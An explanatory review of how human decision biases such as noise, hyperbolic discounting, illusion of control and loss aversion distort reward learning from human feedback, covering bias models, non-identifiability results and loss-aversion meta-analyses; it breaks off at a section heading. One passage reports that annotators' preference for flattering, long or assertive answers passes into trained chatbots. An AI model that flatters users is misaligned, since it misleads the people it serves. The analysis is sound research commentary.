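# Human Decision Biases and Learning from Human Feedback: How Well Established Each Is and Which Ones Matter

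## Expected utility, human feedback and what counts as a bias

Learning from human feedback trains AI systems on what people choose, compare, rate, correct or demonstrate, instead of on a goal that a programmer has written out in full. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape how chatbots behave. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the roots of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the branch of engineering concerned with how best to steer a system.

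Learning from human feedback is useful because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer or a considerate household robot, but most people can look at two attempts and pick the better one. From many such judgements, the system estimates a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes that represents what a person wants, and then learns to act in ways that score highly. Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. Behavioural economists and cognitive scientists have spent decades collecting evidence against this assumption. How badly that evidence undermines the inference depends largely on whether people's errors cancel out or accumulate.

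### The standard of optimal choice

Calling a choice an error requires a standard, and the usual one is expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather. A dry walk with free hands is worth 10 and a soaking is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it.

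Now suppose the umbrella is worth 4, the free-handed walk 8 and the soaking 2. The outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. Choosing well on a person's behalf therefore requires knowing how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as which she prefers. Learning a reward function from behaviour requires the same information.

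These values differ from sums of money because an extra dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. A poor person who turns down a lottery ticket with a favourable average payout may therefore be choosing optimally. This makes biases harder to spot, because an experimenter observes the money but has to guess the utility.

Some philosophers reject expected utility theory even as a claim about how people should choose. One argument for the theory is that a person who repeats a gamble many times will almost certainly average close to its expected value, but this has little force for someone choosing a career once. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the view that the theory covers all rational preferences. A "bias" is a systematic departure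 from optimal choice that pushes in a predictable direction and does not average out. What counts as a bias therefore depends on the standard of optimal choice, and a critic of that standard may find some of the departures reasonable.

Choices over time need a further rule. Under the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, a person multiplies the utility of an outcome k periods away by 1/(1 + ρ)^k, where ρ is the discount rate. The rate can be high or low, since impatience alone breaks no rule, but it must not change with the delay. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If utility is proportional to money for such small sums, $110 tomorrow is worth more than $100 now whenever ρ is below 10% a day. Moving both payments back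 by 30 days shrinks both values by the same factor, so constant discounting requires the same answer to both questions.

People who do not discount the future at a constant rate may well make a plan and abandon it a month later, so many economists regard the pattern as a mistake. Frederick and colleagues are more cautious, noting that people who discount this way do not regard it as an error and that Samuelson himself denied that his discounting formula had any connection to welfare. Constant discounting is a convenient standard, but the case that rationality requires it is weaker than the case for expected utility.

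### From choices to a reward function

In typical RLHF, an annotator, someone a developer pays or asks to judge outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a five- or eight-step scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that developers have tended to reduce even the eight-step scale to a choice between A and B before training.

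Annotators disagree a good deal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite two influential language-model projects in which people who judged the same outputs disagreed in roughly 27% of cases. If a learner took every choice as proof that the chosen answer was better, it would soon have contradictory proofs. Developers therefore use a model of choice with room for error, and the most widely used is the noisy-rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann-rational. It is the assumption that people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in the option's value. For two options it comes to this:

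P(A over B) = logistic(β × (reward of A − reward of B)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the better option approaches 100%.

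This particular curve has two common justifications, neither based on observations of annotators. The first assumes that an annotator perceives the value of each option with a random error added and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the formula follows exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the second, deriving the formula as the description that assumes least about a person who settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best.

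Jeon and colleagues also show that the formula applies to other kinds of feedback. A demonstration counts as a choice among all the behaviours the person could have shown, a shove to a robot's arm as a choice among possible shoves, and pressing the off switch as a choice against letting the robot carry on. In each case the learner starts with a belief about the person's reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the reward functions under which the observed choice was likely. A fault in the model of choice therefore affects nearly every method of this kind, not only the comparison of chatbot answers.

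The learner uses the formula in reverse, inferring the reward gap from the annotators' choices. If annotators choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, the odds in favour of A are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so β times the reward gap is about 1. With β set to 1, A's reward exceeds B's by about 1. A share of 88% would imply a gap of about 2, and 95% a gap of about 3.

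From choice shares, the learner can recover only the differences between rewards, not their absolute levels, because adding 10 to both rewards changes no choice. It also cannot separate β from the gap between rewards, because a gap of 2 with β at 0.5 produces the same 73% as a gap of 1 with β at 1. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the experimenter already knows the rewards. The standard version of the model fixes β at 1.

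### Why a bias does more harm than noise

Decision noise is random inconsistency in choice. It is tolerable because it favors neither option, so more data averages it out. Suppose A and B are equally good and the annotators are merely noisy, so that each comparison is a coin flip. A hundred comparisons might split 56 to 44 and suggest a small advantage for A, but with ten thousand, A's share will be very near 50% and the estimated gap between A and B will be very near its true value of 0.

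Suppose instead that the annotators have a constant pull of size 1 towards A. Perhaps A is longer or more confidently worded, and this sways them even though, on reflection, they would not want it to. With β = 1 and a true gap of 0, the probability of choosing A is logistic(0 + 1), or 73%. A true gap of 1 without the pull would produce the same share, so a learner with the standard model will estimate a gap of 1. More comparisons only narrow the margin of error around this wrong estimate.

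| Number of comparisons | Estimated gap, noise only (95% margin) | Estimated gap, noise plus a pull of 1 (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.39 | 1 ± 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.04 | 1 ± 0.04 |

The true gap is 0 throughout, but after a hundred comparisons the biased data nearly rule out that value. After ten thousand, the learner's estimate is precise but wrong.

Such influences appear in practice. Lambert mentions annotators who give disproportionate weight to an answer's opening words, as well as preferences for length, certain formatting and answers that flatter the user, and warns that these tendencies pass easily into the finished model. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which people favoured assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help.

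Estimating β instead of assuming it cannot fix the problem in this example, because with a true gap of 0 the formula gives 50%, not 73%, for every value of β. It may help more in other cases. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noisy-rational model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that setting β too high is particularly harmful.

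A bias can come to resemble noise. Suppose annotators have a pull of 1 towards whichever answer appears first on the screen, and a developer shuffles the order. If A is truly better by 1, annotators choose it 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, or 69% overall. The learner then infers a gap of 0.8 instead of 1. A somewhat lower β would produce the same understatement, and A still comes out ahead. Shuffling keeps the pull from favouring either answer overall, but it would not correct a pull towards longer answers, because an answer's length doesn't change with its position.

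The damage a bias does therefore depends on whether it correlates with some feature of the options and whether most annotators share it, since biases that vary from person to person largely average out across many annotators. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that most methods still treat people as noisy but unbiased. They suspect this is mainly for convenience, since simple models of people keep the learning problem tractable.

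### Five departures and their neighbours

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases and had a learner infer their rewards from their behaviour. A learner that treated a biased person as noisy-rational could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. The simulations mostly used small artificial environments, and the result's relevance to real people depends on whether they have these biases.

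Chan and colleagues open with five departures from optimal decision-making. In hyperbolic discounting, the value a person places on a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows and more slowly later, as in the $100 and $110 example. Scope insensitivity is valuing a good with too little regard to its quantity. People under the illusion of control expect more success in a chance event than the odds warrant because they feel able to influence it. Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. The fifth departure, decision noise, is the only one the standard model already allows for.

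The paper introduces the five with the words "to name a few", so the list isn't meant to be complete. It cites a single handbook of cognitive science for them, which is ordinary practice for a paper about algorithms but leaves open how well the evidence supports each one. The simulations also include people who are too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events, people who look only a short way ahead, and people who judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasted.

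Other omissions matter because they are hard to separate from items on the list. A person who refuses a gamble may dread the loss or may overestimate its probability, so evidence on loss aversion is hard to interpret without evidence on how people weigh probabilities. Framing and context effects, in which a choice shifts with the wording of a question or the other options available, are similarly hard to separate from decision noise. They look like random inconsistency when the wording varies between questions, but they push all annotators in one direction when everyone reads the same instructions.

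### What it takes to establish a bias

A famous experiment is weak evidence on its own. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, describes a large replication project published in *Nature*. That result applied about as much to economics, business and political science as to psychology. A finding about human bias supported only by its original study should perhaps start at even odds.

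The most basic test is direct replication, in which other researchers repeat the original procedure with new and preferably many more participants. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a volunteer-compiled catalogue that carries a warning to check its entries, includes a 1998 claim that people who had been thinking about professors did 13 percentage points better on a trivia quiz than people who had been thinking about football hooligans. Across many laboratories and 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.02 points. But a single replication is often less conclusive. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined methods for judging replications in a project that covered 274 effects, and found that one original study and one replication of typical size often provide too little information for a definite verdict.

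Researchers can analyse the same data in different ways and get different results. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises a project in which more than 450 independent researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, but the average effect shrank from 0.73 to 0.49 standard deviations. A registered report removes much of this freedom. The journal reviews and accepts the study plan before the researchers collect any data, so they cannot choose the analysis after seeing the results. The journal also cannot reject the paper for finding no effect.

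When a bias has been studied many times, a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the studies, gives a better estimate of its size than any single study. But journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so a plain average of published results is too high, and a trustworthy meta-analysis has to correct for the missing studies. When López-Nicolás combined originals and replications using methods that make this correction, the estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. For learning from feedback, the size of a bias matters as much as its existence, since a pull of 0.1 in the worked example would have moved the share of choices from 50% to only 52.5%.

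A further test is whether a bias persists when real money is at stake, because people may choose differently than they do in hypothetical questions about money. But a bias that appears only in hypothetical choices could still affect annotators' judgements, since annotators seldom live with the consequences of the answers they pick.

The most demanding requirement is that an effect survive when experimenters remove its rival explanations. Replication can't establish this, because an exact repeat of a flawed experiment has the same flaw. Suppose that people reliably turn down an even bet to win or lose $10. They may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or they may prefer to leave things as they are when the stakes are trivial. The refusals will replicate under either explanation, and a learner with the standard model will mispredict them, so the pattern is worth knowing about even if its cause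 is disputed. But the learner should discount extra weight on losses when it estimates what a person wants only if the first explanation is right, since under the second there is no extra weight to discount.

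## Biases written as equations, and why behaviour alone cannot reveal them

To find out how a bias would mislead a learner, researchers first have to write it as an equation. Chan and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each affects what comes next. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions open to her, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. She multiplies the value of a future reward by γ for every step of delay. In the discounted-utility model, γ is 1/(1 + ρ). "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour use the same framework, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice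 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

An optimal person picks, in every state, the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Working this out directly would mean following every possible future to its end. The Bellman equation avoids that by expressing the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × [r + γV(s′)]

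Here s′ is a possible next state, P(s′) is its probability after the action, r is the reward for moving there, and Σ sums over all possible next states. The value of a state is what its best action yields on average, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. V appears on both sides, so a computer starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. The guesses converge on a single answer because each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

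One of Chan and colleagues' test environments is a five-by-five frozen lake. A walker earns up to 4 for reaching a reward square and loses 10 for falling into a hole. She moves in the direction she intends with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Suppose a reward of 4 lies straight ahead, with a hole on her left and plain ice on her right. Ignoring later moves, stepping forward has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = 2.2. If the alternative were a certain reward of 1.5, stepping forward would be optimal.

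### Altering the equation one part at a time

In Chan and colleagues' scheme, each bias changes one part of the Bellman equation, and a parameter sets the size of the change. Decision noise replaces the maximum over actions with an average weighted by e^(βQ), where Q is an action's value. The walker now chooses by the noisy-rational model, stepping forward 67% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 10. At β = 1 she therefore values her position at about 2.0 instead of 2.2, as if she allowed for her own future mistakes.

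This noise need not be a mistake. Rawat and Rust derive the same choice probabilities for people who always choose optimally, assuming the person sees part of each option's value that the observer does not. A commuter who takes the slow road one day in five may be inconsistent, or she may have a parcel to drop off on those days.

Two other biases change the probabilities the walker believes in. For the illusion of control, Chan and colleagues raise each true probability to the power n and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

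believed P(s′) = P(s′)^n / Σ P^n

At n = 1 the walker's beliefs are correct. At n = 2, success gets 0.8² = 0.64 and each slip gets 0.1² = 0.01. Dividing by the total of 0.66 gives a believed success rate of about 0.97. As n grows, she treats the likeliest outcome as certain, and as n approaches 0 she treats all possible outcomes as equally likely. For optimism, the believed probability is proportional to P(s′) × e^(ω × (r + γV(s′))), so a positive ω inflates the chances of good outcomes and a negative ω those of bad ones. Applied to the step towards the reward, the two formulas give these beliefs:

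| Formula and parameter | Reaches the reward | Slips into the hole | Slips onto ice | Believed value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Illusion of control, n = 2 | 97.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Illusion of control, n = 0.1 | 38.1% | 30.9% | 30.9% | −1.6 |
| Optimism, ω = 0.1 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Pessimism, ω = −0.1 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 11.0% | −0.6 |

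The exponent formula doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good or bad, so the hole and the plain ice always get the same probability. This makes it a poor match for what psychologists mean by the illusion of control. Ellen Langer, who introduced the term in 1975, meant an inflated expectation of personal success. For a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning, the exponent formula with n = 2 lowers the believed chance to about 0.01%. The optimism formula is closer to Langer's definition. With ω = 1 and a prize worth 3, it raises the same 1% to about 17%. But it does so whether or not the player played any part in the draw, and neither formula has a term for the feeling of playing a part, which separates an illusion of control from ordinary optimism.

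Loss aversion and scope insensitivity change how large rewards feel. Chan and colleagues replace r with ln(1 + r) for a gain and with −λ × ln(1 + |r|) for a loss, where ln is the natural logarithm and λ is the parameter they call c. At λ = 1, stepping forward feels worth 0.8 × 1.61 − 0.1 × 2.40 = 1.05 and the certain reward feels worth 0.92, so the walker still steps forward. At λ = 2, stepping forward feels worth only 0.81, so she takes the certain reward.

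The logarithm makes the formula insensitive to scope, since a reward of 100 feels less than twice as good as a reward of 10. But no parameter controls this compression, so a simulation cannot vary scope insensitivity separately from loss aversion, and even with λ = 1 the formula does not describe an unbiased person. The formula also evaluates each step separately. Someone who wins 5 and then loses 5 has broken even, but at λ = 2 the two steps together feel like −1.8. The reference point is always zero, whereas in psychologists' accounts it can shift with what a person expects or how the choice is worded.

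The scheme also changes how rewards add up. A person who attends to extremes replaces r + γV(s′) with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′). With α near 0 she cares only about the immediate reward, and with α near 1 only about the highest single reward to come. An evening with rewards of 1, 5 and 2 is then no better than one with a single reward of 5. Chan and colleagues intend this to represent duration neglect, the habit of judging an experience by its peak and not its length. But duration neglect concerns how people rate experiences afterwards, including painful ones, in which the most intense moment is the worst. The formula instead describes how someone plans, and it always picks out the best moment.

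The remaining changes concern discounting. A myopic person either has a discount factor γ below the correct one or counts only the next h steps. A reward of 4 after a delay of five moves is worth 3.8 at γ = 0.99, about 0.13 at γ = 0.5, and nothing to a person with h = 4. The correct γ is known in a simulation because it is part of the environment, but nobody knows it for a real person, whose low γ may be impatience rather than a bias.

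For hyperbolic discounting, Chan and colleagues adopt a formula in which the value of a move is (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)), where a larger k means a stronger preference for rewards now. If there are no other rewards along the way, a reward R that is d steps away has the value R/(1 + kdR). This curve is hyperbolic, but it cannot produce the preference reversal in the $100 and $110 example. The reciprocal of the value is 1/R + kd, and the better option is the one with the smaller reciprocal. To choose between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, the person compares 1/100 with 1/110 + k. Delaying both payments by 30 days adds 30k to each side, so her preference stays the same.

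*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a formula that does produce the reversal. It divides each reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay from the present in days. With k = 1, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow by 100 to 55, but $110 on day 31 beats $100 on day 30 by about 3.4 to 3.2. A simulation that uses the first formula therefore tests a steep and oddly shaped impatience, but not the broken plans that most people associate with the bias.

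### One behaviour, many explanations

Some ambiguity remains even when the learner has the right model of choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour determines a reward function only up to a term that depends on the state. For example, adding a reward for entering a square and subtracting the equivalent for leaving it wouldn't change the walker's best route. This ambiguity is fairly harmless as long as the environment doesn't change, because the same actions are best under all the candidate reward functions.

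A worse ambiguity appears when the person's way of deciding is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. All her biases belong to the planner. They show that even a learner given her behaviour in every possible situation cannot recover her reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

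The walker who turned down the step and accepted the certain 1.5 may want the rewards on the lake and give losses double weight. She may instead want nothing and move by fixed habit. Or she may want only to make the exact movements she makes, and succeed perfectly, or want to avoid those movements and always choose the action she values least. All four accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation cannot show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an AI system does on her behalf, some reward function remains possible under which the system falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

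Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify a person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must generate the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The "fixed habit" account adds only a few lines to that program, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few characters, so a person's true reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

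Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than these. They argue that it would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including why an arbitrary number sways bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

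These arguments are not very strong, because an explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that fits. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, and if brains pursue goals imperfectly, describing them that way might be the most compact explanation. The sign reversal is harder to answer. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. If the reversed account is two bits longer than the true one, it is a quarter as probable, and observing more behaviour will never change that ratio.

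An engineer can safely use either of two physical theories that make the same predictions, but two accounts of a person's preferences can make the same predictions and still lead an AI system to treat her in opposite ways. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, illustrates the physics case with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A commenter on the post illustrates the preference case with someone who drinks coffee every morning, who may want the coffee or may want to give it up and keep failing. By similar reasoning, a system could conclude that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

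*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a much less contrived kind of person. The user chooses repeatedly among slot machines and learns from the wins and losses, but misperceives some of them. Suppose she notices every win but mistakes a fifth of her losses for wins. A machine that pays out half the time then seems to pay out 60% of the time, and she treats it exactly as an accurate user would treat one that really did. An observer who sees only which machines she plays, not what they pay, can do no better than guess whether she is biased.

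An observer who can interfere sometimes does better. If the observer forces one machine to lose repeatedly, an accurate user gives up on it, whereas a user with confirmation bias explains the losses away and keeps playing. In simulations, sixteen forced losses distinguished the two quite reliably. The method fails for a user who overlooks some of her wins but never mistakes a loss for a win. Biechy and colleagues also warn that sixteen losses in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes.

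### Assuming particular biases

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a learner needs them too.

Evans and colleagues had already built a learner of this kind. It allows for only a few ways of deciding, all with some noise. A person may discount hyperbolically or not at all, and may hold false beliefs about the world. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one of their examples, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to a closer shop,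 and if she simply preferred the café, she would have kept walking. The learner can attribute her behaviour to a lot of noise, but its main other explanation is that she is "naive", meaning that she expected her later self to share her present priorities and did not foresee the temptation. In that case, she values the café only slightly more than the doughnuts. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes would foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid the shop.

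This changes what the learner infers from the same choices. Evans and colleagues showed it three trips by a person who ate doughnuts on two of them, and it put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of fifty human judges who saw the same trips, 54% (±7 points) chose the café. That is rather weak support, since the margin includes an even split. It also shows only that the learner agrees with people's guesses about a fictional character, who had no real preferences to get right. When judges knew nothing about a person's earlier trips or what she knew, they more often explained her route by false beliefs or plain preference than by temptation.

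The approach depends on including roughly the right biases in the list. Evans reports in the slides *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* that treating a systematic bias as noise can lead to arbitrarily mistaken inferences, even in simple problems of temptation and procrastination. Evans also reports that a learner with a suitable model can recover the true preferences in such problems. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically does not generally contain enough information to identify the best course of action for them.

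Other researchers have tried to assume less. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used a neural network to learn the planner from data, but Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over the noisy-rational model as very limited. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the person starts out choosing badly and improves with practice. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others. A simpler option is to keep the noisy-rational model and lower β where bias seems likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that earlier work of this kind adjusts β for a whole scenario, and so discounts the sound answers in it along with the biased ones.

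A learner might look at a person's reasoning as well as her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in the hand either because she expects to win or because she expects to lose and wants to flatter her opponent. Her reasoning would show which explanation is true, but reading it from her brain requires knowing what her brain states represent. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) hopes that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough to let a system make sense of everything people have written about psychology. He is unsure, because some biases look very much like preferences. He considers anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on what people will pay, formally close to a taste.

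### Is loss aversion an error or a preference?

Some biases are fairly easy to classify as errors. A walker who believes her steps succeed 97% of the time when the true figure is 80% is wrong about the lake, and would presumably want a helper to use the true odds. Loss aversion is harder to classify because it concerns how much an outcome matters to her. Chan and colleagues note that changing the felt size of rewards is equivalent to giving an unbiased person a different reward function. The walker with λ = 2 behaves exactly like a rational walker who really does have twice as much to lose, so watching her walk cannot show whether her loss aversion is an error or a preference. A helper choosing for her should step forward and collect an average of 2.2 if it is an error, but take the certain 1.5 if it is a preference.

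There is a good case for calling loss aversion an error. Gains and losses exist only relative to a reference point, which can move when nothing of substance has changed. Someone who rejects an outcome described as a loss but accepts the same outcome described as a smaller gain cannot be right both times. In the long run, a person who turns down every small favourable bet because each might lose will also almost certainly end up poorer than someone who accepts them all, and she may well regret the policy once she sees the totals.

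One reason to respect loss aversion is that losing can hurt. If a loss causes twice as much distress as an equal gain causes pleasure, that distress is part of the outcome, and an expected utility calculation has to include it. A helper that ignored it would be maximising a user's bank balance rather than their welfare. It is also not obvious that a developer should settle the philosophers' dispute about risk aversion on behalf of every user.

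One could ask people which of their choices they stand by after reflection. This helps when someone's choices clearly conflict with what she wants, like the smoker in Evans's slides who smokes every week and wishes to quit. But people's answers after reflection are not always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people contradict expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer.

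The two positions probably apply to different cases. If a loss will hurt as much as the person expects, a helper should give it the extra weight. If she overestimates how much it will hurt, or if the extra weight disappears when the question is reworded, correcting for that weight would serve her better. A single λ estimated from her choices mixes these cases together, so a learner would need to know why she refuses a bet as well as how often.

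## Gambles with gains and losses: loss aversion

Whether loss aversion is an error or a preference matters only if people are loss averse. Loss aversion is probably the most famous of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulate, but researchers still disagree about whether a typical person weighs a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain or roughly the same.

### The value function and the figure of 2.25

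The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people care about gains and losses from a reference point, not about the total wealth they would end up with. The 1992 version of the theory has this value function:

value of gaining x = x^a

value of losing x = −λ × x^a

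The exponent a is usually a little below 1, so the second $100 won or lost matters slightly less than the first. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, makes the curve steeper for losses, with a kink at the reference point. Prospect theory also adjusts the probabilities, but this doesn't affect an even bet if the adjustment is the same for gains and losses.

A person with this value function accepts an even chance of winning G or losing L if G^a is greater than λ × L^a. If a is 1, the possible win has to be more than λ times the possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25, so someone who might lose $100 would need a possible win of more than $225. With their estimate of 0.88 for a, the figure rises to about $251, because each extra dollar of winnings counts for less.

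Ordinary expected utility theory has trouble explaining refusals on this scale. Someone who owns $50,000 and whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth needs a possible win of only $100.20 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, cite proofs by the economist Matthew Rabin and others that a utility curve bent sharply enough to explain refusals of small bets would imply bizarre caution about large ones. Small bets are therefore the best test for loss aversion, since ordinary risk aversion should hardly affect them.

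λ is harder to measure than the formula suggests. Researchers can estimate it only from bets that combine a gain with a loss, because in a choice between two losses λ multiplies both sides and cancels out. Some researchers also use different exponents for gains and losses, which makes λ depend on the currency unit. If the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a person with a λ of 2 in dollars has a λ of 1.26 in cents, even though her choices are the same.

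The figure of 2.25 rests on little evidence. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that most people find even bets "distinctly unattractive", but the psychologist Eldad Yechiam points out that their paper reported no experiment to support this (discussed in Collins, 2019, *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*). The figure itself dates from 1992. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who chose between lotteries in three sessions with no money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman reported the median student's λ and gave no indication of how much λ varied among the students.

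Researchers have used the number ever since, notably in simulations of financial markets. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2.25 as its benchmark for human loss aversion, with a range of 2.00 to 2.50, and gives the original sample size as 300.

### Three averages

In the largest meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues tried to include every empirical paper that estimated λ. They collected 607 estimates from 150 articles, which covered laboratory experiments, surveys, share prices and television game shows. The average λ was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of a study's design made much difference to the estimate.

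A typical estimate is lower than that average. In the 2021 version, Brown and colleagues report that 94% of the raw estimates were above 1 but that half were below 1.69. A few very high values pull the mean up, and averages of ratios tend to be high even without such values. As Zeif and Yechiam point out, if one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another does the opposite, their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two tendencies are equal and opposite. Brown and colleagues also had to fill in a missing standard error for 192 of the 607 estimates, and the standard error helps determine how much an estimate counts.

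*A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) included only published experiments on mixed bets for which the raw data could be obtained. It fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them, so differences between the original researchers' formulas could not affect the result. The 19 estimates, from 17 articles, had an average λ of 1.31. The lower end of the confidence interval was about 1.1, and only six of the estimates were significantly above 1.

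In *Loss aversion is not robust* (2025), Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data on lotteries in which gains and losses were equal in size and came in no particular order. Yechiam and Tarabeih's *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) reports the result as a λ of 1.07, not significantly different from 1.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average λ | Win needed to accept an even chance of losing $100 |
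|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from 150 articles | 1.955 | $196 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | Raw data from 17 articles, refitted with one model | 1.31 | $131 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Brown and colleagues' data, gains and losses equal and unordered | 1.07 | $107 |

The last column assumes that a is 1. A person with the first λ would refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, while a person with either of the other two would accept it. None of the three averages falls within the 2.00 to 2.50 range that the 2026 paper treats as the human norm.

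The largest meta-analysis isn't necessarily the best guide to how people will choose in a new situation. *From strong exceptions to parameter spaces* (2025), the introduction to a journal issue on meta-analyses in economic psychology, warns that many studies with similar settings can bias an average in ways that are hard to correct. This is a serious concern for λ, because many researchers have measured it with the same kind of list. There is also some evidence that journals prefer high values. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of 109 estimates from research on consumers' brand choices. It put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and found lower values in unpublished studies.

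### How the list of bets affects the answer

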